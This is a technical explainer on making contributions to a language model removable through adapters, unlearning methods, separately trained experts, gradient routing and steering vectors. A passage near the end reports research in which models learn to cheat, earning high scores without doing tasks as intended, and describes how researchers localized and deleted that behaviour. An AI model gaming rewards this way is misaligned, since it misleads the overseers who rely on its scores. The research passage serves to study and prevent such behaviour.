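If a weight is 1.0 and an adapter adds 0.003, the sum is 1.003. The closest numbers in the format are 1.0 and 1.0078125, so the computer rounds the sum to 1.0 and the merge has no effect on this weight. To undo the merge, the operator subtracts 0.003 and gets 0.997, which the computer rounds to 0.99609375. The weight is now about 0.0039 too low, an error larger than the original update.

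Adding an update of 0.006 to a weight of 1.0 and then subtracting it restores the original weight. The sum rounds up to 1.0078125, and subtracting 0.006 gives about 1.0018, which rounds back to 1.0. The spacing between representable numbers changes at every power of two, and errors arise when the two roundings happen at different spacings. When the spacing is the same, the two roundings usually cancel.

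Subtracting a merged adapter leaves errors about as small as the rounding that bfloat16 imposes anyway, so users would probably notice nothing. But the weights no longer match the original file, so the developer can't prove the removal by comparing the two. Keeping the original checkpoint and reloading it solves this problem. It also works if the operator has lost the adapter. One of Hugging Face's merging commands doesn't keep the adapter's weights in memory, so without a saved copy there would be nothing to subtract.

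A developer can also avoid merging. *S-LoRA* (2023) presents a system for serving thousands of separate adapters at once, so having many contributors is not in itself a reason to merge their adapters.

### Training outside the adapter

Some common settings change more of the model than A and B. Many layers add a fixed number, called a bias, to each of their outputs, and a developer can train these biases along with the adapter. According to the documentation of MindNLP, another software library, a model trained this way will not give the base model's output even with the adapter disabled. Hugging Face's library can also train other whole parts of the model, such as the table that turns words into numbers. Two of the variants it supports, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, alter the base weights before training starts. In all these cases, the developer can again undo the association's contribution by restoring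 the original checkpoint, if they have done no further training since.

Further training with the adapter attached is harder to deal with, because detaching the adapter doesn't undo it. Suppose safety training works best when a certain weight in the running model equals 5. The base weight is 2, and the association's adapter adds 1. A safety adapter trained on top of both learns to add 2. When the association leaves and the developer detaches its adapter, the weight falls to 4. If the safety adapter had been trained without the association's, it would have learned to add 3, and the weight would now be 5. Real training has no fixed target for each weight, but it does adjust the weights it can change to suit the rest of the running model.

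The developer could do all its safety training with the association's adapter detached. Removing the adapter would then give exactly base+S. Until it was removed, though, users would be talking to a combination that had never been safety-trained as a whole, and the developer would have to test that combination separately. Alternatively, the developer could train with the adapter attached and retrain the safety adapter when the association leaves. Retraining takes more compute, but until then the deployed model is the one that received the safety training.

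### Exact removal by isolation

A developer may have too many contributors to give each one an adapter. Methods for exact removal from a shared system are older than low-rank adapters. The best known is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) describes how SISA works and proposes a successor.

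SISA divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' decisions. Within a shard, it divides the data into slices and adds them one at a time, saving a checkpoint after each. If someone withdraws data from the fourth slice, the developer returns to the checkpoint saved after the third and retrains from there on the remaining data. The other shards need no retraining. The withdrawn data no longer influences the system because every part that learned from it has been replaced. A withdrawal from the first slice invalidates every checkpoint in the shard, so if withdrawals reach the first slice of every shard, the developer has to retrain the whole system from scratch.

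The successor, S3T, replaces the saved checkpoints with adapter layers. In the first stage, the developer trains an adapter on the network's last layer, numbered layer 1, using slice 1. In the second, it freezes that adapter and trains one on the layer before it, using slices 1 and 2. This continues until the adapter on layer L has been trained on all L slices. (A slice can also have several layers.) The adapter on layer i therefore depends only on slices 1 to i. When a contributor withdraws from slice i, the developer switches off the adapters on layers i to L, and the model can stay in service without immediate retraining.

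Suppose there are five slices and the hospice conversations are in slice 3. The developer switches off layers 3, 4 and 5. The removal is exact because layers 1 and 2 never received anything from the association. But it also removes the influence of slices 4 and 5, which nobody withdrew, so it falls short of counterfactual removal.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reduce the waste by training several versions with the slices in different orders and switching to whichever version retains the most. For five slices, rotating the order gives five versions:

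| Order of slices | Layers left if slice 3 is withdrawn | Layers left if slices 1 and 3 are withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 1 | 1 |

If only the association leaves, the developer can use the version trained on slice 3 last and keep all the training from the other four slices. If the contributor in slice 1 also leaves, the best version keeps only the two layers trained on slices 4 and 5, and loses the training from slice 2.

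A developer who knows which contributors are likely to leave can put them last. Suppose the next withdrawal will come from slice 1 with probability 0.5, slice 2 with probability 0.4 and slice 3 with probability 0.1. In the order 1, 2, 3, the expected number of layers left after the withdrawal is 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.6. Reversing the order raises this to 1.4. But the last slice trains only one layer, while the first contributes to all of them, so a contributor placed last may have less influence on the model.

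Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measure capacity as the expected number of deletion requests before the system needs retraining from scratch. With m shards, L slices and B orders, it grows roughly as mL log(m × min(B, L)), compared with mL log m for SISA. Training more than L orders therefore does not increase capacity. In a test with five shards of 32 slices, S3T with eight orders handled 1.6 times as many requests as SISA. That ratio rose to 2.3 with more shards and to three with more slices. Over 1,000 requests on a set of small images, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T to process deletions, and retraining after every request took 25 times as long as S3T.

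These figures describe many separate requests spread over the data. Removing an association's 5,000 conversations would count as one request if the developer had kept them in one slice, but if they were scattered, the association's departure could disable most of the system.

Training layer by layer had little effect on accuracy. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on instructions and compared S3T with ordinary fine-tuning on tests of knowledge and common sense. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama-2-7B scored 43.6% with S3T and 43.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, and Llama-3-8B scored 59.6% and 59.2%. The largest loss was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where Llama-2-7B scored 43.0% with S3T and 46.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. None of these tests measured whether a contributed habit would be as strong with S3T as with ordinary fine-tuning.

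### Designs made for removal

Giving each contributor a separate module is simpler, whether the module is an adapter or a much larger expert like those in FlexOlmo. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman and Van Durme) trains one adapter for each group of documents. For each question, a retriever compares the question with samples from each group and chooses the best-matching adapter that the user has permission to use. If someone withdraws a document, the developer retrains only the adapter that learned from it, which has less than 0.1% as many weights as the base model. Retraining one adapter took up to 80 times less computation than fine-tuning on the whole collection.

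They tested this on text from 21 websites with four models of about seven billion weights each, measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Removing an adapter also removed the knowledge stored in it. With every adapter available, Llama-2 had a perplexity of 2.4 on documents from the training sites, compared with 15.2 without the adapter for the site in question. For Mistral, the figures were 1.9 and 28.2.

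The developer fits the retriever, which chooses among the adapters, on samples from every group, so deleting the association's adapter leaves a trace of its text in the retriever. A full removal should include refitting the retriever, which takes little compute. Choosing adapters by subject suits the hospice association, whose habit concerns end-of-life questions. It would work less well for a general value such as candor, which applies to questions on any subject.

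*Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) applies the same principle to individual users. All users share a frozen base model and four subject adapters. Each user also has a *proxy*, a directory of 2 to 5 megabytes that holds a small personal adapter, steering vectors for style, and a list of numbers that shifts the choice of subject adapter. Training on a user's preferences uses the base model as a reference but changes only the proxy, so information passes from the shared parts to the proxy and never back.

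During deletion, the system first runs the model without the proxy and compares its word frequencies with those of a model that was never personalized. It then overwrites the directory with zeros, deletes it, and logs the event. The comparison uses KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Because word choice is random, two samples from the same unpersonalized model differed by about 0.15, so Schneider and colleagues accepted anything up to twice that. With two base models and four invented users, the average divergence was about 0.21, and 82% of comparisons passed for one model and 89% for the other.

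Schneider and colleagues attribute the failures to random variation, since the shared weights never held any user data. If so, the 11% to 18% failure rate is a false-alarm rate. Accepting up to three times the noise would raise the pass rates to 97% and 99% but make the check more likely to miss a real leftover. The assurance comes from the design, as they say. They also propose a later extension that would update the shared subject adapters from users' interactions, with added noise to protect privacy. Deleting a proxy would then no longer remove everything the user had contributed.

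Although the hospice association's contribution would be for everyone, the developer could store it the same way as a personal proxy, provided that no other part of the system learned from the contribution.

*VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a module designed specifically for values. It is an adapter only in a loose sense, because it is a separate model that rewrites the base model's answers. One component scores how strongly an answer expresses each of ten basic values, such as security and self-direction, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Another turns an instruction like "make this more conservation-oriented" into changes in those scores. The rewriter then writes a new answer that aims to match the adjusted scores. Chen and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning, with one reward for matching the target scores and another for preserving the original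 meaning.

The rewriter, built on a four-billion-parameter model, scored 0.873 for consistency with the original answer. The best of the larger commercial models prompted to do the same task scored 0.841. Training raised the rewriter's similarity to the target values from 0.67 to 0.71. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on similarity, at about 0.75, but its consistency was between 0.49 and 0.61.

An operator can restore the base model's answers by no longer sending them through the rewriter. Removing one contributor's values is that easy only if the contributor supplied an instruction or a set of target numbers. Chen and colleagues trained the rewriter on about 45,000 examples covering all ten values. If the association's conversations had been among them, their influence would be mixed into the rewriter's weights, as it would after ordinary fine-tuning. The design also fits the association's habit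 poorly, because a rewriter rewarded for preserving meaning has little freedom to turn a list of treatments into a question about what the patient wants.

Chen and colleagues also measured what they call value drift. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems shifted its values by 0.077 on their scale. Fine-tuning it on the rewriter's output instead shifted them by 0.044, with almost no change in mathematical accuracy. If even mathematics training shifts a model's values, an adapter meant only to add knowledge probably does too, and detaching it would remove both the knowledge and the shift. But fine-tuning on the rewriter's output puts the rewriter's influence in the base weights, so switching off the rewriter cannot remove it.

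Removal can also be much finer-grained. In *Initializing and Retrofitting Key-Value Adaptors for Traceable Model Editing*, Zhu, Lan and colleagues (2025) add individual pieces of knowledge to a GPT model as separate pairs of vectors and report a first attempt at removing them. This method suits facts better than it suits a habit spread over 5,000 conversations.

### Several adapters in one model

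Detaching one of several adapters restores the exact weights the model would have without it, but the change in behavior depends on the remaining adapters. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added four public adapters, for mathematics, programming, general language tasks and medicine, to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, and the success rate on a programming test fell from 62.8% to 44.5%.

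On the mathematics test, the four adapters' separate effects add up to a loss of about 10.6 points, close to the 10.5 points lost in the merge, so the merge seems mostly to have combined damage that each adapter did alone. Yet when Aharon and colleagues halved every adapter's strength, accuracy returned to 70.5%, so the damage was not proportional to strength. Fleshman and Van Durme found far worse damage when they averaged the three best-matching adapters for Gemma instead of using only the best one, which raised its perplexity from 3.1 to 1,456. A developer that merges contributors' adapters should therefore test the remaining combination whenever a contributor leaves, and may have to choose new strengths.

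In *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, Zou (2026) combined an adapter trained on medical text with one trained to follow instructions. As the medical adapter's share increased, the model began to write out its reasoning even though it was prompted not to. Zou reports that this happened 3 to 15 times as often as with the instruction adapter alone. But that comparison gives the medical adapter full weight and the instruction adapter none, so it describes replacing one adapter with the other more than merging them.

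Zou suggests that the base model already tended to write out its reasoning and that the instruction adapter had suppressed this. If so, revoking a contribution by detaching its adapter can bring back behavior that the adapter was suppressing, which the developer may never have seen in the deployed model. Zou acknowledges that the medical material may instead be the source, since it may contain written-out reasoning that the adapter trained on it learned to imitate.

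Aharon and colleagues also checked 80 public adapters sampled from search results for two base models. An adapter passed if its settings file named the intended base model and the total size of its changes was not close to zero. Only six passed. Eighteen did not load, and of the other 62, 41 had been made for a different base model and 11 changed almost nothing. The sample shows how easily an operator can attach an adapter to the wrong model. It doesn't show that most public adapters are defective, because many of the mismatched ones would work properly on their own base models.

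A mismatch between an adapter and its base model can greatly reduce accuracy. One adapter listed for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3, and adding it to the four merged adapters reduced mathematics accuracy from 61.5% to 38.1%. On ten short prompts, it had looked no different from a working adapter. An adapter with almost no effect causes a different problem. The model behaves the same before and after detachment, so a contributor can't tell from its behavior whether the removal worked.

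An adapter fits only the base model it was trained on, so the association's adapter would need retraining whenever the developer changed the base model. If the developer had to ask permission each time, the association could leave by declining, and the developer would release the next model without the association's adapter.

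## Expert modules trained by separate contributors

A contributor with a large body of material can train a whole block of the network instead of a small adapter. Language models alternate between attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and feedforward blocks, which process each token separately and usually contain most of the weights. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feedforward block with several parallel ones, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. If a contributor's material has affected only one expert, the developer can remove the contribution by deleting that expert.

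In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the developer trains all the experts and the router together on all the data, so a contributor can't withdraw their contribution by removing an expert. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) report in *EMO* that the experts in such models tend to specialize in things like prepositions and punctuation. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy on that subject fell by about 10 percentage points. They trained their own model, also called EMO, so that all the tokens in a document share a pool of experts. Keeping only a quarter of its experts lowered accuracy by about one point.

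But EMO's groups of experts form around subjects, so the hospice association's conversations would probably share experts with other medical text. To make a contribution removable, the developer has to reserve a module for it before training starts. Wang and colleagues object that such fixed divisions restrict what a model can learn and lower its performance.

### Experts trained apart

*FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets organizations contribute to a model without handing over their data. It starts from a public model with seven billion weights, trained on general web text. Each contributor uses a copy of it to build a model with two experts. One is the public model's feedforward block, which stays frozen, as do the attention layers. The other starts as a copy of that block, and the contributor trains it on their own data.

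Every contributor trains a new expert to work alongside the same frozen public expert, so the new experts work reasonably well together when the developer puts them in one model. A version without this coordinated training averaged 38.8 on 24 tests, barely above the public model's 36.9.

The router holds one row of numbers for each expert. It multiplies each row by the token's activations to get a score, and the scores determine how much each expert contributes to the output. Developers normally train all the rows together. In FlexOlmo, each contributor trains its own row next to the public expert's frozen row, and the developer then stacks the rows. To remove a contributor, the developer deletes its expert and its row.

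Suppose the hospice expert scores 3 for a token in a question about chemotherapy, the public expert 2 and a mathematics expert 1. The router exponentiates the scores and divides by the total, giving shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. After the developer deletes the hospice expert and its row, the other two have shares of 0.73 and 0.27. They would have had the same shares if the association had never taken part, because no other expert, row or shared layer depends on its data. Deletion therefore achieves counterfactual removal by construction, and keeps any experts that other contributors have added since.

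The developer must also delete the row, because it is derived from the contributor's text. Each row starts as the average embedding of a sample of the contributor's documents (an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's content), and Shi and colleagues then train it further. *MetaMoE* (2026), which proposes a related design, points out that sharing the average reveals something about the private data, and dilutes it by mixing in public documents. According to *MetaMoE*, one document can move the average by at most 2B/N, where B bounds the length of an embedding and N is the number of documents. For 5,000 conversations, that is 0.0004B, so a leftover row would reveal far more about the association's subject than about any one conversation.

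### What separation costs

Shi and colleagues compared FlexOlmo with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on everybody's data at once. Both covered four kinds of text: general web pages, mathematics, code and educational material. These are the averages over the 24 tests:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Unrestricted mixture, equal compute (half the data) | 46.3 |
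| Unrestricted mixture, equal data (twice the compute) | 51.5 |

Training the modules separately did not lower the score at equal compute, but it lowered the score by 3.7 points at equal data. Wang and colleagues' objection therefore holds for a developer with compute to spare, but the loss is modest compared with the gain over the public model.

In a larger version with seven contributed experts, Shi and colleagues deleted the one trained on news. The model got worse at writing news articles, but its performance on unrelated tasks was largely unaffected. However, news is a fairly self-contained subject, whereas an expert trained to be candid would affect answers on every subject.

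The benefits of different contributions can also overlap. On a group of nine multiple-choice tests, each of the seven contributed experts alone scored below the public model's 68.7, but the combined model scored 70.8. When one contributor leaves, the developer may lose part of an improvement that no single contributor produced.

Contributors to FlexOlmo keep their files, but the experts they hand over can still reproduce some of the text. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave a model the first 32 tokens of each, and tried ten times to get it to reproduce the rest. They recovered 1.6% of the documents from a model trained on the mathematics data alone, 0.7% from FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert included, and 0.1% from the public model, which had never seen the mathematics data. An association that tested the model after leaving might likewise recover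 a few of its own documents, which alone would not show that the removal had failed. For contributors with sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training methods that add noise to protect privacy.

Training a whole expert suits contributors with a lot of data. Each expert added to FlexOlmo accounts for about 4.3 billion of the full model's 37 billion weights, and each contributor trained its expert on 50 billion tokens. If the hospice conversations average 1,000 tokens each, they come to 5 million tokens, a ten-thousandth as many. The association could pool its material with other medical charities to gather enough to train an expert, but then no charity could withdraw without removing the others' contributions too or having the expert retrained.

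### Tuning the router jointly

FlexOlmo has an optional last step that may weaken its guarantee. Each contributor trains a classifier to distinguish its own data from the public data, then uses it to pick public documents that resemble its own. The developer tunes all the router's rows together on these documents and other public text. This tuning uses no private text and raises the four-expert average from 46.7 to 47.8.

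Shi and colleagues did not measure whether this tuning weakens the guarantee, but the procedure suggests that it does. The association's data influenced which public documents the developer used, and the developer adjusted the other contributors' rows while the association's expert was present. Suppose an educational expert and the public expert both scored 2 on a chemotherapy token before tuning. The association's hospice expert handles such tokens better, so tuning lowers the educational expert's score to 1.5. After the association leaves, the educational expert has a share of 0.38 and the public expert has 0.62. If the association had never taken part, tuning might have left them at 0.5 each.

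The leftover influence is probably small, because the full model's router has only about a million numbers and can't store much text. It can still change which experts are used for a medical question. A developer who saves the rows before the tuning can remove this influence when the association leaves, by restoring the other contributors' rows and tuning them again without the documents chosen for the association. The tuning used 5 billion tokens, a tenth of what it took to train one expert. The developer can also skip the tuning, which lowers performance by 1.1 points in both the four-expert and the eight-expert model.

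### Why post-training changes shared layers

FlexOlmo's experts learn by predicting ordinary text, as models do in *pretraining*, the long first stage of training. Most of the way a chatbot responds comes from *post-training*, the later stage that uses example answers and reinforcement learning. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extend FlexOlmo's approach to post-training with a method called BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route). They started from a chatbot with seven billion weights and added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety.

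Freezing all the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, no longer worked. A tool-use expert trained that way scored 20.3 on a test of calling software functions, barely above the 19.6 scored by a model with no tool-use training. When the researchers also let the embedding and output layers change, it scored 46.4. The embedding layer converts tokens into activations, the output layer converts activations into predictions, and tool use relies on special tokens that the original model had never learned. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the reward did not rise while the shared layers were frozen.

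Morrison and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly adds knowledge, which feedforward blocks can hold, while post-training changes broader behavior, including what the attention layers attend to. BAR therefore unfreezes the shared layers in stages. While a contributor continues training on ordinary text, BAR updates only the new expert. It also updates the embedding and output layers during supervised fine-tuning, and all the shared layers during reinforcement learning.

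Each contributor has its own version of the shared layers after training, and BAR averages these versions. It then trains the router on a 5% sample of every contributor's fine-tuning data. The finished model averaged 49.1 across seven categories of tests, compared with 31.3 for the original chatbot. A single model trained on everyone's data scored 47.8 when only post-training was repeated and 50.5 when the preceding stage of training was repeated too.

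### What deleting a BAR expert would leave

Because of the averaging, deleting a contributor's expert no longer deletes all of that contributor's influence. Suppose an attention weight is 10.4 in the mathematics contributor's version, 10.2 in the code contributor's, 10.0 in the tool-use contributor's and 11.0 in the hospice association's. The combined model uses the average, 10.4. If the developer deletes the association's expert, this weight stays at 10.4 instead of changing to 10.2, the average of the other three versions.

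In general, the leftover difference is (h − m)/k, where h is the departing contributor's value, m is the average of the others' values, and k is the number of contributors, including the departing one. The difference shrinks as more contributors join, but it is in layers that process every token. The router has also learned directly from a sample of the association's conversations.

If the developer has kept every contributor's version of the shared layers, it can correct both problems by averaging the remaining versions again and retraining the router without the association's data. Apart from random variation, this produces the model that BAR would have built without the association. Morrison and colleagues used a similar procedure to replace an old code expert with a better one, which raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and changed no other category's score by more than two points.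 They did not test deletion without a replacement. A developer that has kept only the averaged layers can't make this correction. One that has trained the combined model further would lose that training by rebuilding the model.

Values are especially likely to leave this kind of residue, because contributors usually teach them in post-training. The safety results show how widely such behavior can spread across experts:

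| Experts in the model | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 51.3 |
| Mathematics added | 69.5 |
| Code added | 72.4 |
| Tool use added | 74.9 |
| Safety added | 94.0 |

Adding a mathematics expert raised the safety score by 18 points, although mathematics problems don't teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The improvement seems to come from general chat data that Morrison and colleagues mixed into every expert's fine-tuning. The mathematics expert scored 43.2 on safety, below the original chatbot, when fine-tuned on mathematics alone, compared with 72.7 at the same stage when the general data was included. An expert's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate what the model would lose without it.

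If the contributor of the safety expert withdrew, the right target score would be 74.9, not 51.3. The counterfactual model exists in this case because Morrison and colleagues first built the combination without the safety expert. They could measure the residual effect by deleting only the safety expert's blocks from the final model and comparing its score with 74.9, but they report no such test. The comparison should also include helpfulness. The score for answering harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 98.8 to 88.0 after they added the safety expert, so a complete withdrawal should reverse most of that loss.

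The safety expert also gives some reason to think that a value can stay mostly within its own module. It was trained only with supervised fine-tuning, so its attention layers stayed frozen, yet it scored 94.6 on safety before the merge. Outside its own blocks, the safety data could change only the embedding layer, the output layer and the router. Deleting those blocks would still leave the safety expert's effect on the merged attention layers, because BAR includes its unchanged copy in the average, which dilutes what the mathematics and code experts learned. If the mathematics expert moved an attention weight by 0.4 and no other expert moved it, the average of four versions would move by 0.1, compared with 0.13 without the safety expert. The hospice conversations need no special tokens, so the association might be able to freeze the embedding and output layers as well. A contribution that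 works through reinforcement learning, such as a set of preference rankings, would probably be harder to confine.

### Directing updates during pretraining

In *gradient routing*, the developer trains one model on all the data and controls which weights each batch can change, so contributors don't have to train anything separately. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method that uses this approach, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). The researchers, from AE Studio and Anthropic, wanted to give trusted users access to knowledge, such as virology, that a developer might withhold from others.

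GRAM adds several small modules to each feedforward block, which becomes the *core*. An operator turns each module on or off with a switch mᵢ, and the output is

core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

where h is the block's input and Eᵢ is module i. There is no learned router. The label on the data determines what happens during training. For a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module both run, and the module always learns from the batch. The shared weights, meaning the core and all the attention and embedding layers, learn from it only with a set probability called the *auxiliary spread*. For a batch of general text, the shared weights always learn. With another set probability, the *core robustness*, a randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the model works well whether its modules are on or off.

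Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the general-purpose weights as temporarily frozen while the model learns from virology text. This is a simplification, because in the experiment on real scientific papers the auxiliary spread was 0.5, so the general-purpose weights also learned from about half of the virology batches. Letting them learn improves the model but makes removal less complete.

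Even with an auxiliary spread of zero, removal might not be exact, because the shared weights learn during some general batches while the virology module is running and can adjust to what it does. Safety training with the association's adapter attached has the same problem. Deletion would be exact by construction only if the core robustness were also zero, so that the shared weights never learned with a module running. However, at zero core robustness, general performance was good with the modules off but noticeably worse with one on. Roland and colleagues always kept one setting above zero while varying the other, so they don't report how well a fully isolated version would work.

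### Comparison with filtered data

Roland and colleagues measure knowledge with a *compute ratio*. They train an ordinary model on all the data and find what fraction of its training it needed to match the prediction error of the model they are testing. Suppose the ordinary model trained for 100,000 steps. If GRAM without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did after 60,000 steps, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6.

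Successful removal should give the same ratio as a model trained on data with the virology papers filtered out. That ratio is not zero, because general text also teaches a model much of what it needs to predict a virology paper. Roland and colleagues trained this counterfactual model for comparison. They also fine-tuned each model briefly on the removed material to see how much came back. The filtered model's recovery serves as a baseline, which most of the unlearning studies lacked.

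In their smallest experiment, they trained models on children's stories and treated four of the 48 topics as removable. The comparison included ordinary low-rank adapters and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make uncertain predictions about the unwanted material. The table shows average compute ratios:

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
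|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM matched the filtered models within experimental error, before and after the fine-tuning. MaxEnt recovered almost completely, so much of the knowledge must have remained in its weights. The adapters' low scores on removed topics don't show better removal, since their general performance was lower too.

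The results were similar for a model with 800 million weights, trained on web text, code and scientific papers. Its four removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from a removed subject restored little more of that subject in GRAM than in the filtered models, but it reversed most of MaxEnt's unlearning. GRAM used about a fifth of the compute of training the five filtered models. When no labels were missing, adapters on a frozen base removed the subjects about as well as GRAM did, but performance generally fell when several adapters were on at once, which did not happen with GRAM's modules.

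Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of the filtered models at every size, and larger models without a subject's module fell further behind the ordinary model on that subject. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept. They attribute this to a change in how they combined updates from different batches. The new procedure strengthened the modules' training, but they still used the extra auxiliary data that had compensated for the old procedure.

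In one version of the experiment, Roland and colleagues removed half the labels and let every module learn from the unlabeled text. GRAM's compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, while filtering and adapters, which treated all unlabeled text as general, both scored 0.85. They suspect that a module already specialized in a subject absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabeled text on that subject. This is useful for access control, such as keeping virology from untrusted users, but it can be a problem for revocation. If the hospice association's module absorbed unlabeled conversations from the nurses' college, deleting that module would also remove part of the nurses' contribution.

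### From capabilities to behavior

GRAM's experiments measure a capability, how well a model predicts text on a subject, and don't test values, such as what it recommends or refuses. Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. BAR's results are a reason for concern because reinforcement learning on mathematics failed unless the shared layers could change. If post-training moved some of a module's influence into the core, deleting the module would not remove that part. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and says it may never do so. It also warns that some knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate cleanly, and a value that affects answers on many subjects could be even harder to separate.

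In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closer to values by applying gradient routing to a behavior in post-training. They wanted to stop models from learning to cheat, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. They attached two adapters to a frozen model and used an imperfect detector to flag cheating. Flagged attempts trained only the adapter they planned to delete, while all other attempts trained both. Deleting that adapter from a model with eight billion weights nearly eliminated cheating, including kinds the detector could not recognize, and the model kept its improvement on the task.

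The method can fail in ways that would also matter for revocation. Both adapters learn from unflagged attempts, so some useful skills may end up in the adapter the developer deletes. The remaining adapter may also learn undetected cheating if it has too little in common with the detected kind. As in GRAM, the remaining weights also train while the removable ones are running, so deletion is not exact.

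Deletion can also remove too much. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on recorded programming sessions, about half of which contained cheating. When prompted to cheat, a model trained only on the honest sessions did so on roughly 30% of tasks, but the fine-tuned model never did once its adapter was deleted. The test used a single training run per method and 99 tasks, and both models rarely cheated without the prompt. The lower rate may be welcome for safety, but it would be an overshoot for revocation, which aims to recover the model that would have existed without the cheating sessions. Subtracting a fine-tuning update can cause a similar overshoot.

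## Activation steering: removal at run time and from edited weights

A steering vector takes up far less space than an expert module. To build one from the hospice conversations, the developer needs something to contrast them with, such as versions of the same conversations in which the assistant lists treatments first. The developer runs the model on both sets, records the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

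v = average activation on the association's answers − average activation on the contrasting answers

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes this difference of means as the most common construction. The contrasting answers shape v as much as the association's answers do, so if another contributor wrote the contrasting answers, v would also have to change when that contributor withdrew.

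While the model runs, the operator replaces the activations h at that layer with h + αv. Suppose the two averages are (2.0, 0.5) and (1.2, 0.5), so v is (0.8, 0). Setting α = 2 changes an activation of (1.0, 3.0) to (2.6, 3.0). Setting α = 0 leaves it unchanged, so the model computes what it would have computed if the association had never taken part. For new conversations, switching the vector off is therefore as exact as detaching an adapter, but neither undoes any training the developer did while the vector or adapter was active.

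In *preventative steering*, the developer adds a vector during fine-tuning to limit how much of an unwanted trait the model learns, then deploys the model without the vector. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that this only partly suppressed the trait. Any effect the vector had is in the trained weights, so the operator can't remove it by setting α to zero.

### What remains in a running conversation

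A model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token it processes, and its attention layers use them when processing later tokens. This *key-value cache* avoids reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token. If the vector was on during earlier turns, the cache still reflects it after the operator sets α to zero.

Belitsky and colleagues show that changing only the cache can steer a model. After the model had read the prompt, they changed the cached keys and values of a single token once, and this influenced everything the model wrote afterwards. On a test of science questions, this raised the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Llama model from 74.3% to 79.3%, though results on mathematics problems were mixed.

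In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a vector for a concept, such as death or truth, while a 32-billion-weight Qwen model cached the first turn of a conversation, whose text was fixed. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect this, the probability of "yes" was 39.9%, compared with 0.8% when they had injected nothing. Without the document, the injection made almost no difference. It also hardly changed answers to factual questions, but it shifted answers to questions of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, by up to 8 percentage points. Contributed values mostly concern questions without a single right answer, so a removed vector may continue to affect them more than it affects facts.

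Switching a vector off partway through a reply may also be too late to remove its effect. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tested low-rank adapters on 18 models and six tasks. An adapter active only while the model read the question kept 83% of its benefit, while one active only during the answer kept 12%. A vector has more chances to affect a long reply about end-of-life care than a short test answer, so the gap might be smaller for the association's habit.

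The persistence seems to depend more on stored results than on a lasting change in how the model computes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. In all 14 cases, this eliminated the effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. An operator can therefore clear the cache and have the model reread the conversation with α at zero.

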